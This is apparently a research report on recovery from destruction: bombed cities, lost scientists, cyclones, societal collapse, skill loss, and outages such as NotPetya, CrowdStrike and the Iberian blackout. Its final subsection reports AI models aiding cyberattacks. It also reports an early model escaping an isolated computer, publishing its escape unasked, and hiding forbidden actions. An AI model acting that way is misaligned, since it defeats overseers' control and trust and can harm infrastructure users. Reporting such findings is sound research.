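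Japan's income per person passed its pre-war peak in the mid-1950s and then rose far above any path that pre-war figures would have suggested. American aid helped by paying for food and raw materials in the early years, and American orders during the Korean War kept Japanese factories busy. Davis and Weinstein found that reconstruction spending directed at particular cities accounted for less than one percentage point of growth between 1947 and 1960 in the four worst-hit cities, which grew by 55% to 96%. But that estimate leaves out food aid, income support and industrial subsidies available across the country, so it doesn't measure what outside help contributed to Japan's recovery.

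Germany's recovery is a partial test of how much depends on what happens after a war. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, a review of this research, reports that Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm found that West German cities recovered much as Japan's did, but that the pattern in East Germany was different. The two halves had been one country, with the same technology and schools. After the war, the East had central planning, Soviet removal of industrial equipment and heavy emigration to the West, any of which might explain the difference. Miguel and Roland add that later research on German cities found some evidence that a large enough shock could permanently change a city's size.

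Laos is a clearer exception. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) concludes that the legacy of American bombing has hindered the country's growth and its shift away from subsistence farming. Many of the small bombs dropped there never exploded, and they still injure people and make fields dangerous to farm. In Japan, apart from radiation in two cities, the danger ended when the fires went out, so Davis and Weinstein could treat the bombing as a temporary shock.

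### Lost scientists and lost buildings

Unlike the cases above, German and Austrian universities allow a direct comparison between losing equipment and losing expertise, because they suffered both within about twelve years. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars, and it extended the dismissals to Austria after annexing it in 1938. Allied bombing then damaged many university buildings. The number of Jewish scientists in a department had no obvious bearing on how many bombs hit its buildings. Göttingen, for example, lost many of its best mathematicians and physicists but suffered little bomb damage.

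*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) used these differences to estimate the two effects separately for physics, chemistry and mathematics departments. The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely research output varied between departments.

| Loss | Short-run fall in research output | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of scientists | 0.2 standard deviations | The fall persisted |
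| 10% of buildings and equipment | 0.05 standard deviations | The fall did not persist |

Losing scientists did about four times as much immediate harm as losing the same percentage of physical capital. Bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but departments that had lost scientists were still producing less in 1980, nearly half a century after the first dismissals.

The number of experts lost can't by itself explain such a long delay. If each expert trained one more every five years and nobody retired, even a field that had lost 90% of its experts would return to its old size in about 17 years. The departments probably replaced the lost scientists with less able ones. Good scientists attract other good scientists and choose their successors, and Waldinger found that losing the leading ones was especially harmful. A department can fill every vacant post within a few years and still be worse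 than it was, because the people who would have recognised the best candidates, or persuaded them to come, have left.

The table's figures may not hold as a general ratio between people and equipment. A mathematician needs little more than a library, so research may depend more on people than steelmaking or electricity generation does. Replacing 10% of a department's scientists also does not cost the same as replacing 10% of its buildings. Finally, the estimates compare departments with one another, so an objection similar to the one about the two imaginary cities applies. If the best young physicists chose Munich over Göttingen, Munich gained part of what Göttingen lost, and the lasting fall in Germany's total research could have been smaller than the departmental figures suggest.

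The dismissed physicists' knowledge also survived, although their old departments suffered for decades. Many of them kept working in Britain and the United States, where they trained students and published in journals that Germans could read.

### Cyclones and slow losses

Hsiang and Jina (2014), in *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, found that countries do not recover from storms for at least twenty years. Storms destroy a great deal of property but usually kill a tiny share of the population, so this finding suggests that physical capital does not generally regrow as fast as it did in these universities.

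Hsiang and Jina used weather records to reconstruct every country's exposure to about 6,700 tropical cyclones between 1950 and 2008. This avoids a weakness in earlier disaster research, which relied on damage reports whose quality depends on a country's wealth and politics. They compared each country's growth after a storm with its own growth at other times, allowing for global shocks and for gradual changes in the country's growth rate. Governments can't influence where cyclones go in a given year, so the timing of the storms is close to random.

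Before this work, economists had proposed four outcomes. Disasters might stimulate growth, lead to better equipment, cause a temporary fall followed by a return to trend, or leave income permanently below its old path. The data fitted only the fourth, as growth slowed slightly for about fifteen years after a storm and then returned to normal without any rebound. The last column of the table applies the delay formula from the first section.

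| Size of cyclone exposure | Income lost after 20 years | Delay at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 3.6% | 2 years |
| Worst tenth begins here | 7.4% | 4 years |
| Worst hundredth begins here | 14.9% | 8 years |
| Largest in the sample | 29.8% | 18 years |

These are level losses, and most are moderate. A loss of 7.4% spread over fifteen years is only about half a percentage point of growth a year, which few people would notice or blame on an old storm. Hsiang and Jina attribute the losses to families and firms spending money on replacing homes and other damaged property instead of on new productive investment. Frequent storms then act like faster wear and tear on everything the country owns. Losses appeared in both rich and poor countries but were smaller where cyclones were common, presumably because people there had already paid for stronger buildings.

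These results differ from those of the bombing studies partly because the comparisons differ. Davis and Weinstein compared cities within Japan, whereas Hsiang and Jina compared a country with its own earlier path. If the whole country pays to repair the damaged coast, the coast can recover relative to other regions while national income stays below trend, and both findings would be correct. Population can also return long before income does. In addition, the wars in Japan and Germany ended with new governments, reforms and large-scale foreign help. A cyclone seldom brings any of these, and investors in a cyclone zone know that another storm will come.

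Hsiang and Jina's estimates may also be too large. In one simulation, the difference between the cyclone climates of China and the Philippines accounts for a gap of 6.2 percentage points in their annual growth, but the actual gap was 5.6 points. Storms would then explain more than the whole gap, leaving no role for China's market reforms or industrial investment. Hsiang and Jina advise caution about the simulations. Their finding of a loss after a single storm held up across many changes of data and method, and it is more credible than their estimates of the combined effect of decades of storms. But it rests on only 39 years of income data, too short a period to distinguish a permanent loss from a very slow recovery.

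### Does equipment regrow while expertise does not?

Other evidence contradicts both parts of the rule that Waldinger's results suggest, which is that lost equipment is replaced but lost expertise is not. By 1999, literacy in Vietnam's heavily bombed districts was no lower than elsewhere, although the war had disrupted schooling for millions. Hiroshima suddenly lost a fifth of its people and still regained its place among Japanese cities. Ordinary skills recover as long as there are enough teachers and newcomers, and both countries had plenty.

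Destroyed equipment can't always be replaced. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021), a study of explosions, fires and floods at research institutions, found that scientists who lost specialised equipment suffered a substantial and persistent fall in research output. A laboratory can reorder a desk or a standard microscope, but no supplier sells a replacement for a collection of samples or an instrument the laboratory has built and adjusted over ten years, which contain much of their owners' knowledge. A similar problem can arise outside science with machines built to order, such as the largest transformers in a power grid.

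Recovery therefore seems to depend more on how easily what was lost can be replaced from elsewhere than on whether it was people or machines. Standard machines and basic schooling are easy to replace because many factories make the machines and many people can teach. Research groups and purpose-built instruments are hard to replace because only a few people know how to recreate them. This explanation fits the university, laboratory and Vietnamese evidence fairly well. It fits the cyclone losses less well, because storms mostly destroy ordinary property. Rebuilding even replaceable property uses money and labour that could have produced something new.

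Replacing what was lost also requires a source that survived. More than a third of Japan's urban population lived in cities that bombing had barely touched, and the farms and most of the railways still worked. Unbombed districts of Vietnam could contribute taxes, materials and migrants to the bombed ones. Germany's universities could eventually learn from the people they had expelled. In the training example, a field with 10% of its experts left recovers in about 17 years, one with 1% left takes about 33, and one with none never recovers this way. None of these studies covers a place that had lost all its experts and could find none elsewhere. That is the relevant comparison if people everywhere let the same skill lapse because AI had taken over the work.

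## Recovery of past societies and the loss of techniques

Bombed Japanese cities and purged German universities belonged to a world that still had engineers, textbooks and trade. Some earlier societies lost much more, including writing, towns and everyday crafts. Most recovered, but they usually took centuries and relearned what they had lost from neighbours who had kept it.

Sabin Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, reviews explanations for societal collapse and uses the archaeologist Joseph Tainter's definition of it as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. This complexity includes specialised occupations, central government, long-distance trade and monumental building. A society can lose these features while most of its people survive, or keep them even after half its population dies.

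### Greece after the Bronze Age palaces

During the Late Bronze Age collapse, around 1200 BC, the palaces of Mycenaean Greece burned, the Hittite empire in what is now Turkey broke up, and attackers destroyed the Syrian trading port of Ugarit. Egypt survived but soon lost its territories in the Levant.

The Greek palaces had kept their accounts in a script now called Linear B. Differences in handwriting suggest that only a few dozen people wrote the tablets found at Pylos, one of the largest palaces. Scribes used the script almost entirely for administration, so once the palaces were gone nobody had a reason to learn it. Greeks then lived without writing for about 400 years. They also stopped building on a large scale, and later Greeks said that giants had built the walls of Mycenae. Ordinary skills lasted much better. People went on farming, sailing, working metal and making pots on the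 wheel, and over the next few centuries they learned to make iron tools.

Around 800 BC, Greeks regained writing by adapting the Phoenician alphabet, which had survived the collapse in cities on the coast of present-day Lebanon. It had about two dozen letters, whereas Linear B had nearly ninety signs for syllables, and far more people learned it. Greece never restored its old order, the palace economy, but it had clearly recovered its ability to develop further by the eighth century BC, when population, trade and towns were all growing.

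Historians still disagree about why the Hittites fell. An old explanation is invasion by raiders from the sea. Sabin Roman objects to such explanations because most societies that fell to invasion, drought or internal conflict had survived the same troubles many times before. On this view, historians need to explain why the society had become fragile. If Roman is right, the size of a shock is a poor guide to whether it will cause a collapse.

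### Britain after Roman rule

Everyday crafts declined much further in Britain than in Greece. Roman administration ended around AD 410, soon after regular shipments of coin had stopped. Within a few decades, potters in most of the country had stopped using the wheel, builders had stopped making brick and mortar, and the towns had largely emptied. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins has argued that material conditions became worse than they had been before the Roman conquest.

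The potter's wheel is a simple machine, but it disappeared when Roman potteries lost their customers. These potteries were large businesses that sold to soldiers and townspeople, used the roads and took payment in coin. Without customers, the potters had no trade to teach apprentices, and households made the pots they still needed by hand.

The losses were uneven. People in western Britain kept writing Latin, and pollution in a sediment core from Aldborough in Yorkshire suggests that iron and lead smelting continued there until about the mid-sixth century.

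Crafts returned at very different times. English rulers were minting coins again in the seventh century. Around 675 the abbot Benedict Biscop brought masons and glassmakers from Gaul to build a monastery at Wearmouth. The monk Bede, who lived there, wrote that the glassmakers taught the English their craft. Pottery made on a fast wheel became common again only in the ninth and tenth centuries. English brickmaking seems to have restarted in the twelfth century, and until then builders reused Roman bricks.

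Recovery therefore took between two and seven centuries, depending on the craft, but relearning the crafts must have taken far less time. Gaul had kept glassmaking throughout, so Biscop, an abbot who could pay for it, only had to send someone across the Channel for glassmakers. For most of those 250 years, hardly anyone in England was rich enough to want glass windows. If Gaul had lost the craft too, Biscop's money would not have been enough to bring it back.

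### The Black Death

Between 1347 and 1351, plague killed between a third and 60% of Europe's people. England's population fell from nearly five million to about half that and did not recover until the seventeenth century. Yet Europe showed few of the usual signs of collapse. Governments continued to collect taxes, universities to teach, and craftsmen to make mechanical clocks and spectacles, both then fairly recent inventions. About a century later, Gutenberg was printing books.

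Survivors of the Black Death were often better off. Land and tools were intact and workers were scarce, so by the mid-fifteenth century an English labourer's wage bought considerably more than before the plague, by some measures about twice as much. The deaths were spread across all trades, so most crafts still had masters to take on apprentices.

The Black Death raised wages in England but damaged the basis of Egypt's economy. Egyptian farming depended on dykes and canals that large numbers of peasants had to repair every year. The historian Stuart Borsch has argued that with too few workers, and landholders who demanded more from those who remained, the irrigation system decayed and output kept falling for generations. Egypt's case is close to the threshold described earlier, because its most important equipment needed a large workforce to keep it running.

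### Downturns in prehistory

Famous collapses are a biased sample, since people remember the dramatic ones. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, looked for population downturns more systematically, in 16 regions from the Arctic to the tropics over 30,000 years. They counted radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites, assuming that more people leave more datable remains. For each region they fitted a curve of steady growth and simulated how far the count could stray from it by chance. They defined a downturn as any period of more than ten years in which the count fell below the simulated range.

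They found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years.

| Length of downturn | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years or less | 47 | 31% |
| 50 to 100 years | 30 | 19% |
| 100 to 500 years | 48 | 31% |
| More than 500 years | 29 | 19% |

Only about a third of the downturns reduced the count by more than half. A downturn is defined as ending when the count returns to the range that chance could produce, so 98 years is the typical time to reach that point, not the time to full recovery. In 86% of cases, the count was still below its starting level when the downturn ended. In the median case, the population had regained roughly four-fifths of what it had lost. Another downturn often began before a population could regain the rest.

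Riris and colleagues mainly found that populations with more frequent downturns resisted later ones better and recovered from them faster. They suggest that survivors learned from each crisis and passed the lessons on. If so, a modern society that has been through few downturns would be less prepared to recover from one. But the way they measured frequency weakens the result. They divided the number of downturns a region had had so far by the length of the current one, so a shorter downturn automatically yields a higher frequency. Short downturns also have less time to become deep, so some of the correlation may come from the way frequency was calculated. Counts of radiocarbon dates also don't show whether people kept their techniques while their numbers fell.

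### Skill loss in a small population

The best-known theory of how isolated people lose techniques concerns Tasmania. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians used about two dozen kinds of tool, while people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that Tasmanians once had more. At one site, stone tools outnumbered bone tools three to one 7,000 years ago and fifteen to one 3,000 years later. Bone tools then disappeared, as did fish bones, and Henrich thinks Tasmanians also stopped making warm sewn clothing.

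His explanation is that a small population produces too few exceptional craftspeople. Suppose that in each generation all *N* learners copy the most skilled person alive. Most of them do worse than their model, typically by an amount α, which is larger for harder skills. Results also vary, by an amount β, so a few learners match or surpass the model through luck or experiment. The average level of skill then changes in each generation by

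−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

A larger *N* helps because the best of many attempts is usually better than the best of a few. The number 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the assumed distribution of errors. Skill improves only if

*N* > e^(α/β − 0.577).

| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Learners needed to keep it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 relevant learners for a given skill, starting from a population of 4,000 and leaving out children, older people and the sex that didn't practise it. In the table, 800 learners could keep a skill of difficulty 7 but would gradually lose one of difficulty 8. Simple skills could improve in the meantime, and Tasmanian stone tools did become somewhat finer. In the model, technology declines until people are left with techniques that their numbers can support, and then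 stays at that lower level.

The same formula helps explain why European crafts survived the plague. Halving *N* has the same effect as making a skill 0.69 units harder. A population with 10,000 learners can keep skills up to a difficulty of about 9.8, and one with 5,000 can keep skills up to about 9.1, so only the skills in the narrow band between those levels would be at risk.

Other archaeologists had proposed that Tasmanians gave up these tools because they were no longer worth the trouble in that climate. Henrich replies that foragers in Tierra del Fuego, which is colder and has similar food sources, used bows, nets, barbed spears, sewn clothing and good canoes. But there is some doubt about what the Tasmanians gave up. The fish bones, for example, may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered.

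Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, take this point much further. They argue that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, bark canoes and shell necklaces, which are all harder to make. The model implies that the harder skills should have been lost first.

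Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the assumption that everyone copies the best practitioner. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where people learn only from their parents, or only copy the most common behaviour, the link between population and skill disappears. People can also make up for a shortage of gifted teachers by practising longer. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival cause of complex toolkits. Six found no effect of population size, and several of those found that environmental risk mattered instead.

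Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that several of those studies used the wrong population size. The theory depends on how many people share information, so a small band in regular contact with its neighbours counts as part of a larger population. They also point out that the model already allows for learning from parents. If people copy the best practitioner only some of the time, skill changes more slowly but the threshold does not change. They left the Tasmanian evidence for another paper.

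Experiments haven't settled whether larger groups build up more skill. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger or better-connected groups did. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), successive groups made paper planes, and the smaller groups' planes improved most. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) found in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* that the effect of population size in formal models depends heavily on how the modeller defines complexity.

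The Tasmanian case is weak evidence that populations lose difficult skills because they are small, since the one undisputed loss was an easy skill. Linear B and the potter's wheel suggest a simpler process, in which people stop practising a technique because it has lost its purpose, and then nobody is left to teach it. This can happen in a population of any size, and to very difficult skills as well as easy ones. In a modern economy, only a few dozen people may know a given difficult skill.

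### Production knowledge that fades with disuse

Researchers can measure this kind of loss in modern industry. Workers usually need fewer hours to build each successive ship or aircraft as they gain experience. If they forget during a pause, the hours should rise again when work resumes.

The classic case is the Liberty ship, a cargo vessel that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. According to the blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, which draws on the researcher César Hidalgo, a 1990 study put the loss of knowledge at 15–25% a month, enough for an idle yard to lose half its knowledge in two and a half to four months. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) returned to the original records, allowed for changes in the kinds of ship each yard was building, and found far lower rates that "may well be zero". The blog post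 gives his estimate as 3–6% a month, which would still halve a yard's knowledge in one to two years, so the corrected figure remains uncertain.

Evidence from aircraft is also mixed. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied production of the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner, and found evidence of both learning and forgetting. After Lockheed cut production sharply in the mid-1970s, it needed more labour per aircraft. But the Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes research on strikes, which interrupt work without a change in demand. That research found that costs of the TriStar and another airliner, the MD-80, rose slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. Strikers return to their old jobs, whereas a firm that cuts production for years permanently loses many of its experienced workers. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational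 Forgetting*, studied ambulance companies and traced forgetting partly to individual workers' skills fading.

These studies all measure how much more slowly or expensively people work after a pause, but the shipyards and Lockheed could still build their products. The best evidence about losing the ability altogether comes from nuclear weapons.

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, that if countries stopped designing these weapons for long enough, the ability to make them could partly disappear. They interviewed weapons designers, who described the judgement that new staff acquire over years of working beside experienced colleagues. They also compared how long national programmes took to build a first bomb, which was about three years for the United States, four for the Soviet Union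 and five for Britain. The later programmes should have been quicker if written knowledge were enough, because both countries knew that a bomb was possible, Soviet spies had obtained detailed designs, and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. However, the American programme had far more money and staff, which explains some of the difference. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that a later generation would have to reinvent much of the work, but they did not claim that the loss would be permanent.

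A similar loss later happened on a small scale. American engineers refurbishing a warhead in the 2000s needed a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that the country had last made in the 1980s. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that nearly all the staff who knew it had retired or left. When a new plant finally produced Fogbank, the material didn't work properly. Engineers eventually found that the original product had depended on an impurity that modern purification removed. The original workers hadn't known the impurity was important, so they couldn't have recorded this in a manual.

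The agency solved the problem within several years, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. It still had old samples to analyse, modern laboratories and a government willing to pay. The case shows that a rich country can lose the knowledge of how to make something it considers vital, and that one missing technique is recoverable when nearly all the related ones survive.

### From foraging to industry a second time

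After a collapse that destroyed nearly everything, survivors might have to repeat much of economic history. *How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) estimates how long each stage would take.

| Stage | Estimated time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging to early farming | About 2,000 years, perhaps 500 after a partial setback | Early farming in the Near East; lengths of prehistoric downturns |
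| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial state | About 2,500 years | Growth of complexity in 23 historical regions |
| Pre-industrial state to industry | About 500 years | Falling share of workers in farming since about 1500 |

The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. The delays calculated in the first section are far shorter because they assume the growth rates of industrial societies. At 0.1% annual growth, a plausible figure for long stretches of earlier history, an economy would take about 690 years to recover from losing half its output and about 2,300 years to recover from losing 90%.

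Jehn calls the figures very rough, and the first is the weakest. He reads the prehistoric downturns as mostly lasting 100 to 500 years, but only 31% of them did. A fall and rise in population also differs from a change from foraging to farming. All three figures assume favourable conditions and come from places that completed the step, so they measure how long success takes, not how likely it is. Humans lived without farming for most of 200,000 years, then took it up independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age. This suggests that climate had been the obstacle and that survivors in a stable climate might not wait so long. Many survivors would also keep crops, livestock and some knowledge of farming, so they would not have to start from the beginning.

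The middle step has happened many times, including in China, Europe and the Americas. Industrialisation arguably happened independently only once, in Britain, and spread from there. Later countries could copy it, which is why China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in only 50 years. After a worldwide collapse there would be nobody to copy, so Jehn expects the slower figure of 500 years to apply, if industry returns at all.

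Past collapses can't establish whether the world could recover from a global one, because all of them were regional. The surviving evidence also comes mostly from societies that wrote or built in stone, so little is known about those that did neither and never recovered. Even a complete record would include no society that industrialised, lost its industry in a global collapse and then rebuilt it.

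The industrial revolution happened only once, so arguments about whether it could happen again depend on what made it possible. A second one is less likely if cheap coal was essential, because miners have already taken much of the coal that was easiest to reach. It is more likely if the main obstacle was that nobody had thought of the right inventions. Jehn gives the example of the wheelbarrow, which Europeans could have built long before they did. Survivors would have the remains of many such inventions to examine. They would also find metal that earlier people had refined, much as medieval builders found Roman bricks.

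## Outages, cyberattacks and the repair of infrastructure

Japan's bombed cities and Germany's universities recovered with help from people and places that had survived. Damage to power, communications or computing can also stop the people who would repair it, because engineers need electricity, telephones and working computers to restore any of the three. AI could cause such damage through an attack, a mistake or a fault shared by many systems. Much of the evidence on how long the damage might last comes from three recent failures that AI did not cause.

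### Three failures and how long they lasted

In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malicious software that made the data on infected computers permanently unreadable. It targeted Ukraine but spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) describes the attack's effect on Maersk, which managed nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. The attack stopped work at 17 of the company's 76 ports. Staff rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, but full recovery took nearly two months.

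The recovery could have taken much longer, because Maersk had backups of most of its servers but not of the 150 or so that controlled who could use which system. The company had set these up to restore one another, and NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so employees carried the hard drive to Britain via Nigeria. In the meantime, Maersk took orders by WhatsApp, kept records on paper and still handled about 80% of its usual volume.

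The White House put the total damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that customers of eight listed companies hit directly by the attack lost at least $7.3 billion, four times as much as the companies themselves. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. The losses did not spread significantly to the customers' own customers. The affected firms kept up investment and employment by using their cash and borrowing from banks, so they avoided the cuts that usually make a slump's damage last. An attack that also stopped banks from lending would remove this protection.

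The security company CrowdStrike accidentally caused the second failure in July 2024, when it sent out a faulty update that crashed its customers' Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the company corrected the update after 78 minutes. But many of the crashed machines couldn't download the correction, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Ten days after the update, the number of Windows computers online with CrowdStrike's software was about 99% of its earlier level. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

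The update disabled 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines according to *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024). They included computers at hospitals, banks and airlines. 9to5Mac reported an estimate by Parametrix, an insurance services company, that the 500 largest US companies lost $5.4 billion, including $1.9 billion in healthcare. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that essential institutions could fail together in the same way if they rely on the same AI models. A company that runs its model on its own servers could withdraw a bad version faster than technicians could visit millions of computers, but it could not undo what the model had already done.

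The third failure was physical from the start. On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity within about 90 seconds, which cut off some 60 million people. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the failure to several interacting causes. Voltage rose too quickly for operators to control, generators disconnected to protect themselves, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. Automatic defences switched off some customers, but ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) explains that this could not stop a collapse caused by excess voltage. Restoration took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

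CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* uses card payments and cash withdrawals to calculate that Spanish household spending fell by 34% on the day of the blackout, and that people made up about half of the loss over the next two days. It puts the final cost at less than €400 million, assuming that the blackout affected only household consumption. Spain's main business lobby estimated €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of annual GDP, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Herald, *Post-blackout in Spain and Portugal, companies count the cost* (2025). The lobby also expected oil refineries to need a week or more to resume fully, and some industrial ovens were damaged. Even the higher estimate is far smaller than the lasting loss from an average banking crisis.

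### Restarting a grid while the phones fail

Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start. After a total blackout, operators begin with the few that can start alone, usually hydroelectric plants and some gas plants. Each supplies a small area, or island, and operators gradually add customers and other power stations to it. They must keep supply and demand balanced at every step, or the island collapses and they have to start again. Finally, they synchronise and connect the islands.

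Spain had eight such islands within about three hours, but some of the first attempts had failed and some lines kept disconnecting, Power Peak Digest reported. *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025) records that France began sending power within an hour and eventually supplied up to two gigawatts, while Morocco supplied 0.9 gigawatts. Spain's four running nuclear reactors had shut down safely and took no part in the restart. By 23:00, more than ten hours after the collapse, operators had restored about half of Spain's demand.

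They also had to coordinate all this while communications were failing. Mobile base stations in Portugal have batteries that last two to eight hours, and some critical sites also have generators, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*. The last parts of the Portuguese grid came back after almost 12 hours. GSMA, the mobile operators' association, found that service worsened through the afternoon and evening as backup power ran out. Grid operators normally have their own communication links for this reason, but these also depend on batteries and fuel.

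In a longer blackout, repair crews would also struggle to get diesel for their trucks, because most filling stations need electricity to pump it, and hospitals and water companies need the same diesel for their generators. Crews would need food and some way to pay for things, and eventually they would have to look after their families. Each of these systems can run on its own for a while using stored fuel or charge, so a restart is much easier in the first day than in the second week. The Iberian restart finished before most of these stocks ran out, so it is weak evidence about longer blackouts.

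### Repairs that need new equipment

In all three cases, most of the equipment survived, and engineers could restore service by reinstalling software, changing settings or restarting machines. Most attacks on power grids have also left most of the equipment intact. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, but crews restored it within about six hours by driving to the substations and operating the switches by hand. A grid that only computers could run would have taken longer to restore.

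Software can also destroy machines. The Stuxnet attack wrecked about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and a cyberattack ruined a large generator in a US government test in 2007. Grid planners worry most about large power transformers, which change the voltage of electricity as it moves between power stations, long-distance lines and cities. Manufacturers build these to order, and the largest weigh hundreds of tonnes.

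A buyer might have waited a few months for a power transformer in 2020. By 2024 the wait was two to four years, according to NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft from the council that advises the US president on infrastructure. In mid-2025 the average wait was 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power station to the grid, according to Power Magazine. The wait for the latter had passed 160 weeks by early 2026, ColoradoBiz reported. The supply of small neighbourhood transformers has improved.

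AI is part of the reason for the wait for new transformers. US demand for power-station transformers rose by 274% between 2019 and 2025, according to pv magazine USA (2026), and power developers now compete with data centres for manufacturing slots. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie thinks data centres could account for up to 40% of the US market for electrical equipment, compared with less than 2% in 2020. A boom in data-centre construction could therefore delay grid repairs even if nobody attacks the grid.

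These waiting times overstate how long it would take to recover from one or two transformer failures. Much of a two-year wait is a queue, and in an emergency a government could move a damaged city to the front of it. Utilities also keep spare transformers, share them and move units from less important sites. If hundreds of transformers failed together, recovery could take longer than the published waits, because the spares would run out, everyone would want to be first in the queue, and the factories might lack power themselves. GAO, the US government's auditor, has recommended a plan to help more utilities share equipment. As of May 2026, the Energy Department had not given a date for producing it.

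### When damage arrives faster than repair

The harm also depends on how often failures happen. Suppose that a system runs for 60 days on average before something breaks it, and that each repair takes *R* days. It then runs for

60/(60 + *R*)

of the time. With a three-day repair, that is about 95%. With a 180-day repair, it is 25%.

This assumes that nothing else breaks during a repair, but an attacker has no reason to wait until the repair is finished. Suppose damaging events occur at random, once every 60 days on average, regardless of the state of the system, and a separate crew repairs each one. Then *R*/60 repairs are under way on average, and the share of time with nothing broken is e^(−*R*/60).

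| Repair time | Time running, if nothing breaks during repairs | Time fully intact, if damage keeps coming | Average repairs under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 95% | 95% | 0.05 |
| 14 days | 81% | 79% | 0.2 |
| 60 days | 50% | 37% | 1 |
| 180 days | 25% | 5% | 3 |
| 128 weeks | 6% | under 1% | 15 |

The last column also shows how repairable failures could add up to a permanent loss. A single crew that takes 180 days per repair completes about two repairs a year, while six new failures occur. The backlog grows indefinitely, even though the crew could fix any one of the failures. With four crews, the backlog would stay limited. This is another form of the threshold described earlier in the report, and where it lies depends on the number of crews and spare parts.

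The size of a failure matters less than how long it lasts. An economy that loses a tenth of its capacity for a year loses more than 36 days of output, compared with three days of output in a total shutdown lasting three days. Measured by lost output, the Iberian blackout was a minor event even though it completely cut power to two countries.

Ukraine is the closest real example of repeated damage. Russia began large-scale missile and drone attacks on its power system in October 2022 and often struck again before crews finished repairs. Attacks and occupation removed roughly half of the country's generating capacity. Ukrainians have had long rolling blackouts, but the grid has kept working, helped by imported electricity, donated transformers and air defence. Repairs therefore roughly kept pace with the damage through years of heavy attacks, but wealthy neighbours supplied the parts.

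### What AI adds to attack and defence

AI could make damaging cyberattacks more frequent by doing work that now needs skilled hackers. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. Only a few of the attempts succeeded, and the model's output sometimes included false findings.

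The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, using simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range represents a company's network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take it over completely. In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had taken over the whole network in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. AI companies have since released stronger models, so this result is best treated as a minimum for what current models can do.

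The institute's ranges are easier than many real targets. Nobody is defending them, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The institute said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The ranges are also a poor guide to how long damage would last, because the exercise stops when the attacker wins and nobody tries to repair anything. An attacker who wanted a long blackout would have to get past the mechanical protection on the equipment and then keep the operators from switching back to manual control.

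Developers have also disclosed actions that their AI agents took without permission. In a test that Anthropic described in April 2026, researchers asked an early version of Mythos Preview to break out of an isolated computer and contact one of them. It did both, then published details of its escape on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic also reported that early versions had, in rare cases, taken forbidden actions and tried to hide them. Such concealment could make repairs take much longer, because engineers who can't tell which machines an intruder has altered may have to rebuild all of them, as Maersk did.

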